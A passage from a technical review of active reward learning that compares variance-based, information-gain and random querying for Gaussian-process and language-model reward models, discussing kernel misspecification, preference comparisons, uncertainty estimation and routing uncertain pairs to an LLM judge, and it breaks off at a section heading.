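All these guarantees assume a known kernel. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (2025), a newer analysis of GP-UCB, still treats the length scale and smoothness as known.

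*Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) allows the true reward to differ by up to ε from a function that suits the kernel. For a variant of GP-UCB that splits the region into smaller parts, the average regret over n questions is at most of order √(Γₙ/n) + ε. More ratings shrink the first term but not the second. An earlier bound by Bogunovic and Krause multiplied ε by √Γₙ, so the regret from a wrong kernel could grow with the number of ratings.

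A wrong length scale can affect the predictions and the choice of questions differently. *ALABI* (2026), a method that uses active learning to speed up Bayesian inference, gives an example of length scales that are too short. When they were fitted freely, they were between about 1.6 and 3.2. When the settings forced them to be 0.01 or less, the predictions oscillated, the uncertainty bands became much wider, and the mean moved away from the true function. With a length scale this short, nearly every unrated outcome has the maximum variance, so the maximum-variance rule chooses almost arbitrarily. Its questions are probably not much worse than random ones, even though the predictions are poor.

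If the length scale of one feature is wrong relative to another's, choosing questions by variance can be worse than choosing them at random. Suppose the features include the time of day, which the expert does not care about, and the model gives it a short length scale. The variance is then high for rollouts that differ from rated ones only in their time of day, and the rule uses up ratings on them. Random querying ignores the features, so this error does not affect which rollouts it selects.

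With most kernels, the relation between two points also depends only on how far apart they are. Krause and colleagues compared such a stationary kernel with one that could vary from place to place. For temperature, the flexible kernel estimated from 10 sensors predicted about as well as the stationary one estimated from 40. For rainfall, the flexible kernel predicted better with 20 sensors than the stationary one did with 160. A stationary kernel could also fit an expert's ratings poorly if a small change in grip force makes no difference for a firm grasp but causes a weak one to slip.

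The noise may also vary from one rating to the next. *Improved Regret Analysis in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2025) adapts maximum variance reduction to this case by giving each rating its own noise variance, which the program receives with the rating. An unreliable rating then reduces the posterior variance less, so the rule is more likely to sample the same area again. With human ratings, the program would need to estimate each rating's reliability, for example by asking how sure the expert is.

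### Refitting on ratings that the rule selected

When a program refits the kernel settings after each round, as Daniel and colleagues' algorithm does, the ratings affect the variance and therefore which trajectory the expert rates next. Vakili and colleagues' narrower confidence intervals don't apply in this case, because an error in one rating can influence which trajectories are chosen later.

*Fill-Distance-Guided Active Learning for Causal Function Recovery under Network Interference* (2026) also allows refitting after each round, but states that the resulting error is "outside this guarantee". *Bidirectional Information Flow (BIF)* (2025) includes a regret analysis of GP-UCB with a kernel relearned at every step. The analysis compares the model using the relearned kernel with an ideal model that has the same data and the true kernel, and bounds the effect of the difference between the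 kernels. The bound is reassuring only if the relearned kernel gets close to the true one.

Choosing questions by variance does not in itself invalidate the marginal likelihood. The program chooses each question from information it already has, so the formula for the probability of the ratings stays the same. However, the selected ratings may contain little information about the settings.

To estimate the noise and the length scale, the program needs ratings of similar outcomes, which the maximum-variance rule avoids. If all the rated outcomes are several length scales apart, the model treats their ratings as practically independent, each with variance θ₀² + β. The data then determine only this sum, so the program cannot separate real differences in reward from the expert's inconsistency. Twenty random ratings on the line of 20 length scales would include about four neighbouring pairs less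 than a quarter of a length scale apart, while evenly spaced ratings would include none.

This can make an overly long length scale persist. If the fitted length scale is much too long, σ is small between distant ratings, so a program with an uncertainty threshold stops asking there and never receives the ratings that would expose the error. A length scale that is too short leads to more questions, and some of the new ratings are likely to correct it.

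Krause and colleagues describe two ways to allow for uncertainty about the kernel's settings. One is to average the mutual information over several plausible kernels, which preserves diminishing returns. The other, by Zhu and Stein, alternates between choosing locations that help estimate the kernel and locations that improve predictions. A simpler precaution for expert ratings would be to reserve a few questions for random rollouts and for rollouts nearly the same as ones already rated.

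### Where variance should help

Choosing by variance is most useful when the pool is uneven. Suppose 5% of a large pool of rollouts use an unusual grip that the features clearly distinguish. Twenty random questions have a 36% chance of missing all of them. The maximum-variance rule would ask about one early, because its outcome is far from those already rated. If all the rollouts are within a fraction of a length scale of one another, it hardly matters which ones are chosen.

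A rollout's outcome can be far from all the others because the grip was unfamiliar, which may make it worth rating, or because a force sensor was faulty. Unless the kernel distinguishes these cases, the maximum-variance rule would pick the faulty recording just as readily, while random sampling would rarely pick it.

The uncertainty must also be about behaviour the policy might adopt, and in the corridor much of it was not. Restricting the pool to rollouts from promising policies would help, but it would also make the pool more even, so choosing by variance would have less advantage over choosing at random.

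A designer can check some of this before asking the expert anything. With fixed kernel settings, a program can select 20 rollouts by maximum variance, draw many random sets of 20, and compute for each set the σ that would remain for the rollouts most like the current policy's behaviour. Repeating the calculation with the length scales halved and doubled would show how much any advantage depends on the kernel.

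## Comparisons instead of ratings: what changes for the Gaussian process

The guarantees for maximum-variance and random questions assume that the expert answers with a number. Many researchers instead ask which of two rollouts is better, as developers of language models usually do. Daniel and colleagues rejected comparisons because each yields one bit, compared with Miller's 1.6 to 3.9 bits for a rating. They added that a number can express a strong preference. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, object that people find it hard to assign reward values, so a method that needs such values may be infeasible in many applications.

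### How many bits people actually convey

Both figures in Daniel and colleagues' argument are upper limits. A comparison gives a full bit only if the two answers are equally likely beforehand and the person never makes a mistake. A 20% error rate reduces this to 0.28 bits. Ratings are also noisy. When crowdworkers rated robot clips from 0 to 10, the noise was about 1.3 points, which allows at most 1.3 bits per rating even if the clips are spread evenly over the scale.

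In theory, ratings should also contain at least as much information as a comparison, because the ratings of two items show which is better. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to enter numbers or to choose the larger of two items. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. The table shows the five tasks with a known correct answer. Its last column assumes that both answers are equally likely and that errors in either direction are equally common.

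| Task | Errors, direct comparison | Errors, converted ratings | Median time, comparisons | Median time, ratings | Bits per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s | 0.67 |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s | 0.44 |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s | 0.34 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s | 0.28 |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s | 0.03 |

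Direct comparisons produced fewer errors than ratings on every task that had a correct answer. On the two tasks that had none, workers also disagreed slightly less when they compared. The theoretical argument fails because people do not compare two items by scoring each one and subtracting. The time saving is less certain. If each item appeared in only one pair, the comparison version needed half as many answers, which would explain the whole saving for circles but not for distances or spelling.

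Fewer errors do not guarantee better estimates, because ratings also measure how large a difference is. For three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues estimated the true values from the answers of five randomly chosen workers and repeated this 100 times. Comparisons gave a much smaller squared error for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a somewhat smaller one for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling, ratings were negligibly better (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons ordered the items more accurately on all three tasks.

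Shah and colleagues also derived bounds on the estimation error. With either kind of question, the error falls in proportion to the number of answers, so which is better depends mainly on how noisy each is. But the bounds are too loose to settle a practical case, since they guarantee that comparisons are better only if their noise is at least nine times smaller than the noise in the ratings. The practical advice is to measure both kinds of noise on a few items with known answers. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) likewise assumes that both noise levels are known or measurable. There are no known answers for a robot's behaviour, but repeating questions would at least show how consistent a person is.

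### A reward model that learns from comparisons

Bıyık and colleagues keep the Gaussian process over a hidden reward f(o) and change only the model of the answer. A person who compares rollouts A and B prefers A with probability

P(A preferred) = Φ( (f(A) − f(B)) / √(2β) )

Here β is the noise variance in judging one rollout, so the difference between two judgements has noise variance 2β. Two equally good rollouts give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's advantage grows.

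Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the reward's overall level. The kernel therefore fixes the reward of one arbitrary outcome at zero. This does not harm policy search, because the policy update depends only on differences between rewards. Ignoring the overall level also helps when a rater's standards drift, since a stricter standard lowers the rater's assessment of both rollouts in a pair.

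As with success-or-failure ratings, the posterior is no longer Gaussian, so Bıyık and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which is faster but less accurate than expectation propagation. The posterior mean is the most probable set of rewards given all the answers, and the covariance depends on how sharply the probability falls off around that point. The approximate covariance is (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹, where K contains only kernel values and W is the negated matrix of second derivatives of the log-likelihood.

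One comparison reduces the uncertainty much less than one rating. Suppose two rollouts, A and B, have independent rewards with mean 0 and variance 1, and β is 0.1. If the expert prefers A, its expected reward rises to 0.54, B's falls to −0.54, and σ for each drops only from 1 to 0.84. Rating A instead would have reduced its σ to 0.30 and left B's at 1.

### Why the most uncertain pair can be a poor question

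The program must now choose a pair of trajectories to ask about. The person's answer can be hard to predict because the model lacks information about the rewards, or because the rewards are so close that the choice is nearly a coin toss. The answer adds much information only in the first case, so the pair whose answer is hardest to predict is not always the best one to ask about.

Information gain separates the two, because it subtracts the entropy that would remain on average if the program already knew the rewards:

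h( Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(2β + g) ) ) − E[ h( Φ( (f(A) − f(B)) / √(2β) ) ) ]

Here h(p) is the entropy in bits of an answer with probability p, and g is the posterior variance of the difference between the two rewards:

g = σ²(A) + σ²(B) − 2c(A, B)

where c(A, B) is their posterior covariance. The table applies the formula to five pairs, again with β = 0.1.

| Pair | Variance of each reward | Expected difference | g | Probability of the likelier answer | Information gain |
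|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unfamiliar, unrelated rollouts | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 50% | 0.69 bits |
| Two unfamiliar near-copies | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 50% | 0.04 bits |
| Two familiar rollouts, equally good | 0.005 and 0.005 | 0 | 0.01 | 50% | 0.02 bits |
| One unfamiliar, one familiar | 1 and 0.005 | 0.5 | 1.005 | 68% | 0.53 bits |
| Two familiar rollouts, one clearly better | 0.005 and 0.005 | 2 | 0.01 | almost 100% | 0.00 bits |

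The first three answers are equally unpredictable, but of these only the first gives much information. The fourth is easier to predict than the second and third, yet gives over ten times as much information as either. Adding up the variances of the two rewards is no more reliable, because the total is the same for the near-copies as for the unrelated pair. Choosing the largest posterior variance gave the most information about the reward function with ratings, but with comparisons the program has to use the variance of the difference, the expected difference and the noise together.

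The first row also helps to settle the dispute over bits. With the same noise of 0.1, a rating of either rollout would give 1.73 bits, two and a half times as much as the comparison. The rating loses this advantage only if the standard deviation of its noise is about two and a half times that of a judgement within a comparison. The noise in people's answers may well differ that much between the two kinds of question on the city distances, but probably not on the spelling task.

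The formula that Bıyık and colleagues print for the second term appears to contain an error. It closely approximates the average entropy for a noise variance of β instead of 2β. If two rewards are known exactly and differ by √β, the printed formula gives a score of 0.16 bits, when it should be zero because there is nothing left to learn. Software using this formula would tend to select some of the noisy questions that information gain is supposed to avoid. The score is still zero when both trajectories are the same. Bıyık and colleagues prove this because an older selection method could ask people to compare a trajectory with itself.

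### Random and active questions with the same Gaussian process

Bıyık and colleagues compared their information-gain rule with random querying, using the same Gaussian-process model for both, first with simulated people. In one task, a car had to respond to another car cutting in, and the model used four features, including speed and distance to the other car. In the other, a robot hit a falling capsule towards one of two baskets, and the model used two features. They drew each simulated person's reward at random as a quadratic function of the features and ran each setting five times. In both tasks, the model's predictions improved considerably faster with information gain than with random questions.

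This result depends on the test set. The researchers generated the candidate trajectories from random actions, so in most of them the car barely moved or the robot missed the capsule. They thinned out the test set until the remaining trajectories were all clearly different. They acknowledge that with a much larger test set, random querying could appear to match or even beat active querying, because most test questions would be about the same dull behaviour that random questions cover. The thinned test set is reasonable for a robot that may need any of these behaviours. Neither test set measures how good the best trajectory under the learned reward would be.

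In the study with people, ten participants taught a Fetch robot, a wheeled base with one arm, to play a kind of mini-golf. Each person gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, and it had no information about where the targets were. Each person answered 50 comparisons in shuffled order, with 15 for each of three methods and five random ones for testing. The third method used information gain with a linear reward model. Afterwards, the robot played the best shot according to each learned reward, and the person rated each shot from 1 to 9. The table gives means and standard errors.

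| Method | Correct predictions | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, information gain | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |
| Linear model, information gain | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |

The first method was significantly better than both others on both measures (p < 0.05). This is good evidence for active questions, because real people answered and the two Gaussian-process methods used the same number of questions. But the prediction test had only five questions for each of ten people, so the gap between 0.74 and 0.62 is six answers out of 50. The shot ratings matter more, because they are about what the robot would do.

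The choice of model affected the final shot more than the choice of questions did. A linear reward has its maximum at the edge of what the robot can do, so it cannot favour a target in the middle. Even with questions chosen by information gain, the linear model ended with worse shots than the Gaussian process trained on random questions. The task was designed to show this weakness. When the simulated person's reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, although the Gaussian process eventually caught up. The task also has just two features, which suits a Gaussian process. Bıyık and colleagues note that the computation becomes heavy when there are many features.

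### Hundreds of comparisons for a wearable robot

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) studies what happens with more features. The method is for assistive devices such as exoskeletons. The outcomes that matter to a user, such as the effort of walking, differ from person to person, and nobody can measure them until the user has tried a setting. The program therefore learns two models at once. One predicts outcomes from the device's settings, and the other is a Gaussian process that learns the user's reward for those outcomes from comparisons. The user compares each new setting with the previous one, so each comparison needs only one new trial.

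A question can be informative in theory and still fail if the device does not produce the predicted outcome. Park and Collins's rule, Boundary Lookahead, takes this into account:

1. The program collects a set of settings whose comparison with the previous trial is still undecided and whose outcomes it could learn to predict better.
2. For each candidate setting, it considers the possible outcomes and answers and updates both models accordingly.
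3. It chooses the candidate expected to leave the least unresolved uncertainty, on average, over the whole set from step 1.

The third step measures how much trying a candidate would help with other settings, so a candidate does not score well merely because trying it would remove the uncertainty about itself. The entropy rule for placing temperature sensors lacked this safeguard.

All the results come from simulated users. The main test used 30, each with eight outcomes. Park and Collins counted the comparisons needed before the model correctly predicted 90% of a user's preferences. Random querying needed 958, ordinary information gain 563 and Boundary Lookahead 413. At two minutes per comparison, Boundary Lookahead would save about 18 hours over random querying but would still take almost 14.

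The test deliberately included many pairs with nearly equal rewards. On pairs with a moderate or large difference, Boundary Lookahead reached 90% after about 50 comparisons. Much of the saving therefore came from learning to distinguish outcomes the user values almost equally. When the program chose the best setting overall after 1,000 comparisons, Boundary Lookahead did about as well as ordinary information gain. It did better when the program had to choose again under new restrictions on the settings, where a reward model accurate over a wider range is useful.

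Ordinary information gain sometimes did worse than random querying, both on pairs with a large difference and with the largest number of outcomes tested, where it needed more comparisons. Park and Collins suggest that in high dimensions it tends to choose queries in regions with little data, where plausible reward functions disagree because they extrapolate differently. This resembles the maximum-variance rule's tendency to query the edges.

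With Boundary Lookahead, the Gaussian process kept improving, while a linear reward model levelled off before reaching 90%. This comparison favoured the Gaussian process, because the researchers had drawn the simulated users' rewards from a Gaussian process with the same type of kernel. In a test with three other kinds of simulated user, its errors were still only 6.4% to 7.7% after 1,000 comparisons. That test used only Boundary Lookahead to choose questions, so it is better evidence for the reward model than for that rule. Leaving out an outcome that mattered to the user increased the errors sharply, while adding irrelevant outcomes did modest harm.

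### What informative questions are like for the person answering

Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, point out that information gain selects behaviours that differ from one another, whether or not the person would like any of them. Counting the questions asked does not reveal this drawback. In simulations with a linear reward, the behaviours shown to the user had an average reward near zero, however much the program had already learned.

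The researchers compared information gain, an evolutionary method that generates new behaviours near those the person has ranked highly, and a combination that generates candidates with the evolutionary method and chooses among them by information gain. With eight features, all three learned the simulated preferences about equally well. With 32 features, the combination did best and information gain alone did worst.

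Fourteen people then used all three methods to teach a robot arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to express emotions. Each question asked them to rank three behaviours. Afterwards, they ranked the methods from 0 (worst) to 2 (best). The combination averaged 1.48, the evolutionary method 0.89 and pure information gain 0.63. Participants found information gain fairly easy to use, but were less convinced than with the combination that the robot was adapting to them. Limiting the pool to promising behaviour thus made the questions more pleasant without making them less useful, at least for these tasks.

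### Aiming comparisons at what a person taught poorly

An information-gain rule also depends on the reward model it starts with. If a person first demonstrates the task, the program can base this model on the demonstrations. But someone concentrating on keeping a coffee mug upright may forget to keep it away from people. The model may then give too little weight to distance from people, and the program must use its first questions to correct the mistake.

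In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) correct the starting belief instead. They use a linear reward, with one weight per feature and a Gaussian distribution over the weights. An existing method identifies the features that the demonstrations conveyed poorly, and a language model estimates which features are irrelevant. The program keeps its beliefs about the well-taught features, discards those about the poorly taught ones and sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero. Most of the uncertainty is then about the poorly taught features, so the unchanged information-gain rule selects comparisons about them.

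In simulation, a robot arm carried a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop, starting from ten demonstrations by a simulated person. The researchers chose comparisons by information gain, using either the corrected belief or, as a baseline, the uncorrected one. They scored each method by the true reward of the trajectories it ranked best. Averaged over 20 combinations of task and poorly taught features, the corrected belief scored 13.0% higher than the baseline after five comparisons and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four comparisons in one of these combinations. The corrected belief also outperformed random querying. It outperformed a rule that sought information about the same poorly taught features but started from the uncorrected belief, so asking about the right features was not enough without correcting the belief.

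Merker and colleagues tested the method with 12 people on the coffee task. Each person answered ten comparisons per task with and without the corrected belief, and with and without an explanation that named the feature the robot was unsure about. Both the correction and the explanation significantly improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Participants found the questions easier to answer with an explanation, though they did not consistently prefer having one. Some wanted to weigh all the features themselves.

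In simulation, explanations sometimes backfired. When only one feature had been poorly taught, performance peaked after a few comparisons and then declined. The simulated person considered only the named feature, so the answers gave no information about how to balance it against the others.

The user study favoured the method in two ways. The researchers gave the program the correct list of poorly taught features, but in practice it would have to identify them itself and could make mistakes. They also told participants what the robot should achieve and showed them three good trajectories, so participants applied an assigned standard rather than their own preferences. All four conditions chose questions by information gain, so the study cannot show whether people would have taught the robot just as well with random comparisons and the same corrected belief.

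## Language-model reward models: does uncertainty choose better questions?

The reward models used to train language models learn from tens of thousands of comparisons, whereas a person teaching a robot might answer 50, so a rule that picks more useful comparisons could save a lot of labelling. Here a rollout is a response to a prompt, and the policy is the language model that writes it. The annotator usually compares two responses instead of rating one, and in the 2025 and 2026 experiments the annotator is usually another model.

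### Why an exact Gaussian process does not carry over

UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, contains about 60,000 prompts. With one pair of responses for each prompt, a Gaussian process would have to track 120,000 rewards. Its kernel matrix would have 14.4 billion entries and fill about 115 GB, and the time to factorise it grows with the cube of the number of rewards. The program would have to repeat this work after every batch of answers.

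A Gaussian process should still be able to handle a few thousand comparisons. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) tested one on an artificial ten-dimensional problem, and it ran out of memory after 650 comparisons. This was probably a software problem, because 650 comparisons involve at most 1,300 points, whose kernel matrix takes only about 14 MB.

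The lack of an obvious kernel is a problem at any size. Two responses can differ by a single "not" and deserve opposite ratings, or share almost no words and be equally good. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual solution in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A pretrained language model processes the prompt and the response, and its internal activations at the end of the text serve as features. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, of which there are 768 in the smallest GPT-2 model, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3.

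With a squared-exponential kernel over thousands of features, nearly every response could be far from every other. Most methods therefore treat the network's features as fixed and estimate uncertainty only for a small part of the model.

### Putting the uncertainty in the last layer

Write **z** for the features of a response and **w** for the weights of the last layer, so that the reward is **w**ᵀ**z**. A Bayesian last layer starts with an independent Gaussian for each weight, with mean zero and variance 1/λ. This is a Gaussian process with the kernel **z**ᵀ**z**′/λ. As Bıyık and colleagues did for comparisons, the program uses the Laplace approximation, which here gives the weights the covariance H⁻¹:

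H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) **d** **d**ᵀ

The sum runs over the comparisons so far, **d** is the difference between the features of the two responses, and p is the predicted probability that the preferred response wins. The posterior variance is **z**ᵀH⁻¹**z** for one response's reward and **d**ᵀH⁻¹**d** for the difference between two rewards. With 4,096 features, H takes about 134 MB, no matter how many comparisons the program has collected.

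*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models from ETH Zurich, follows earlier work in leaving out the factor p(1 − p). The program can then update H after each answer without recalculating the old terms. But the factor is never above ¼, so leaving it out gives every comparison the weight of at least four. If a single feature separates two responses by 1 and λ is 1, one comparison should reduce the variance of the difference from 1 to 0.81, but the simplified formula reduces it to 0.5. Without the factor, the variance also no longer depends on the answers, as in an exact Gaussian process with numerical ratings.

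As in the deep-network version of IDRL, the variance leaves out uncertainty about the features. If the network gives a correct and a subtly wrong answer nearly the same features, the variance provides no reason to select that pair for comparison.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use a last layer that is closer to an ordinary Gaussian process. It passes the features **h** through a set of random cosines:

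φ(**h**) = √(2s²/D) cos(W**h** + **b**)

Here D is the number of cosines, s² sets the prior variance, and W and **b** contain random numbers that stay fixed during training. The dot product of two such vectors approximates a squared-exponential kernel. The uncertainty therefore levels off far from the training data, unlike in a linear layer. The method, called SNGP, also restricts the weights of earlier layers so that distances between features better reflect differences between texts.

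The program then divides the predicted reward difference by a factor u, which is 1 when the model is certain and larger when it is not. If the predicted difference is 1.5 and u is 1.45, the probability that the higher-scoring response wins drops from 82% to 74%. The division doesn't change which response is predicted to be better.

### Ensembles and the missing zero point

An ensemble avoids the matrix. The program trains several reward models from different random starting values and uses the standard deviation of their predictions in place of σ. To save computation, the models often share one frozen network and differ only in a small final part, called a head. *RewardUQ* includes a penalty that keeps each head close to its own starting values, so that the heads still differ where the data do not determine the prediction.

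Heads that share features can all be wrong in the same way. The standard deviation of their predictions is also imprecise when there are few heads. With five heads and Gaussian predictions, its typical error is about 35%, so a rule that searches thousands of candidates for the largest value will tend to find overestimates. A LoRA ensemble, which trains small adapters throughout the network, lets its members learn different features but takes more computation. Dropout, an alternative that needs less computation, switches off random parts of one network and measures how much its predictions vary.

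Learning from comparisons causes a further problem for all these methods when they estimate uncertainty about a single response. Suppose one head predicts rewards of 2 and 1 for two responses, and another predicts 7 and 6. The standard deviation for each response is 3.5, but both heads score the first response exactly 1 higher than the second. Since comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the rewards, a large spread may mean only that the heads have different zero points, as Xu and colleagues point out.

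*RewardUQ* reduces this effect by penalising pairs of rewards whose sum is far from zero. Xu and colleagues avoid it by giving the network both responses together and having it predict only the difference in reward. They also note that good numerical ratings would remove the problem, because a rating fixes the level of the reward.

The Bayesian last layer has a similar fault. If both answers to a prompt have the value 3 for a feature that records the topic, the feature cancels in **d**, and comparisons never reduce the uncertainty about its weight. With λ = 1, it adds 9 to the variance of each reward and nothing to the variance of their difference. A program that chooses pairs by adding the two rewards' uncertainties could therefore prefer certain topics for no good reason.

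### Choosing by disagreement since 2017

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. According to Cercola and colleagues, Christiano's team noted that this method made performance worse in some tasks.

The measure of disagreement may be part of the problem. A common version uses only which response each member predicts will win. Suppose four members give response A probabilities of 52%, 51%, 49% and 48%. They split two against two, so measured disagreement is at its maximum. But every probability is close to 50%, so the answer would give less than 0.001 bits of information about which member is right. If the probabilities were 90%, 90%, 10% and 10%, the split would be the same, but the answer would give 0.53 bits.

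In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) provide evidence that the acquisition rule matters. They compared five ways of estimating uncertainty in a neural reward model, including ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation. They tested these on 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking and navigating a maze, with 60 comparisons per task and 12 repetitions, using answers generated from the true reward. With comparisons chosen by information gain, all five methods predicted new answers at least as well as with random querying. Neither disagreement nor plain entropy achieved this for all five.

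Their own method, PreferenceEKF, is a compromise between a Bayesian last layer and tracking uncertainty about every weight. A short initial training run shows in which directions the network's weights move most. The program keeps 200 of these directions and maintains a Gaussian over them. After each answer, it updates the Gaussian with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. This covers uncertainty in every layer, but only along the chosen directions. Training was about five times as fast as with an ensemble.

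The advantage in prediction did not lead to better policies. Policies trained on the reward models from all the active methods performed about equally well, and they matched or did slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. Zhou and Biyik used networks with two layers of 64 units in most tests, and they say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models as large as those used with language models.

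### Are the uncertainty estimates calibrated?

A reward model is calibrated if, among the comparisons where it gives a response a 70% chance of winning, the response wins about 70% of the time. *RewardUQ* compares the calibration of an ensemble of heads, a LoRA ensemble, dropout and a Bayesian last layer. For models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was below 10 percentage points with all four methods.

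The researchers also checked upper and lower limits for each probability, and found errors below one percentage point. This is a weak test, because their measure penalises limits only when the true frequency falls outside them. A model that always gave limits of 0% and 100% would have no error. They also chose each method's settings partly for good calibration, although on a different data set from the one used in the final test.

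Active learning also needs the uncertainty to be higher for pairs that the model is more likely to get wrong. Calibration on average doesn't guarantee this, because a model can be calibrated on average even if its uncertainty is the same for every pair. Xu and colleagues provide more direct evidence on this point. When they sorted test pairs by SNGP's uncertainty, accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. The uncertainty was also higher on two test collections unlike the training data than on the training data itself.

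In *RewardUQ*, model size and the starting network affected performance more than the choice of uncertainty method. The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback. Both methods worked much better when they started from a network already trained as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons than from a general language model. LoRA ensembles and dropout depended less on the starting network because they can adjust its features.

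This is a drawback for active learning, which is most useful when comparisons are scarce. If a project has no suitable reward model to start from, the methods that use little compute give their least reliable uncertainty estimates at the beginning, when they are most needed. *RewardUQ* does not test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better questions or better policies.

### A small gain in reward-model accuracy

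Cercola and colleagues tested variance as a way to choose comparisons for a language-model reward model. They used Pythia-70M, a very small model by current standards, and applied the Laplace approximation to a last layer of about 512 weights. A larger reward model stood in for the human annotator. For each prompt, the policy generated several responses. The program drew a reward function from the posterior and picked the response that scored highest under it. It then chose a second response to compare with the first, using either of two options or a mixture of both. The MaxVar option picked the response whose probability of being preferred to the first had the largest variance, and the other option favoured strong responses.

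The baseline learned from randomly chosen pairs. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons, on which random guessing would score 50%. The figures after 1,400 comparisons are means and standard deviations over three runs, and those after 3,500 come from a single run.

| Choice of pair | 1,400 comparisons | 3,500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1% ± 2.2 | 54.9% |
| MaxVar | 59.6% ± 0.1 | 58.7% |
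| Equal mixture | 59.7% ± 1.4 | 61.6% |
| Strong rival | 59.3% ± 0.1 | 63.5% |

Every active rule did better than random querying. Cercola and colleagues describe the best results as improvements of 6% and 14%. These figures are relative, and the absolute gains are 3.6 and 8.6 percentage points. MaxVar had no clear advantage over choosing a strong rival, and after 3,500 comparisons it did worse. Much of the gain may therefore come from including a promising response in every pair.

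The results are also noisy. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points from sampling 1,000 test comparisons alone. Random querying and MaxVar both scored lower with 3,500 comparisons than with 1,400, which is hard to explain if the differences in the table are reliable. Cercola and colleagues did not measure the quality of the trained policy.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger model

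Xu and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict, as the expert. It is more accurate than the reward model but much slower. The reward model compares two responses, and if u is above a threshold, the program sends both to DeepSeek-R1 and uses its verdict instead, which can be a tie.

The reward model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama network trained on 6,766 comparisons. Xu and colleagues compared their rule with a baseline that sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, which has 2,985 test comparisons, and RM-Bench, which has 11,943. In many of the RM-Bench comparisons, a worse answer has a more attractive style.

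| Test | Share sent to the judge | Uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Sending a random 44% of the RM-Bench pairs to the judge brings about 45% of the possible improvement, while sending the most uncertain 44% brings 69%. The judge takes longer on uncertain pairs, but routing by uncertainty still saves time. On RewardBench, it reached 89.2% accuracy in 245 seconds, while random routing needed 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

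This is good evidence that the uncertainty finds likely errors, but it is not evidence that asking about them teaches the reward model more, because Xu and colleagues do not use the judge's answers for further training. Each answer corrects one pair, whereas in active reward learning it also has to improve the predictions for pairs that nobody has asked about.

They then trained policies with both kinds of routing on about 20,000 prompts. The policy wrote four responses to each prompt, and the program compared them in pairs to determine which to reinforce. They evaluated the policies on three benchmarks. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 measure how often a judge prefers the policy's answers to another model's, and MT-Bench gives a score out of ten. The AlpacaEval results here are corrected for length.

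| Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| Uncertain, 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
| Random, 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
| Uncertain, 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| Random, 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

Routing pairs by uncertainty did better than random routing in five of these six comparisons, and in all three at an intermediate threshold, but the differences are small. On Arena-Hard, sending 6.4% of pairs to the judge at random gave a worse policy than sending none, although the judge is more accurate than the reward model. This suggests that chance can change the score by more than a point, or that the judge's verdicts disturb training when they replace good predictions. The program treats each verdict other than a tie as nearly certain, so a judged pair can affect the policy more than an unjudged one.

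### The most uncertain pairs trained a worse policy

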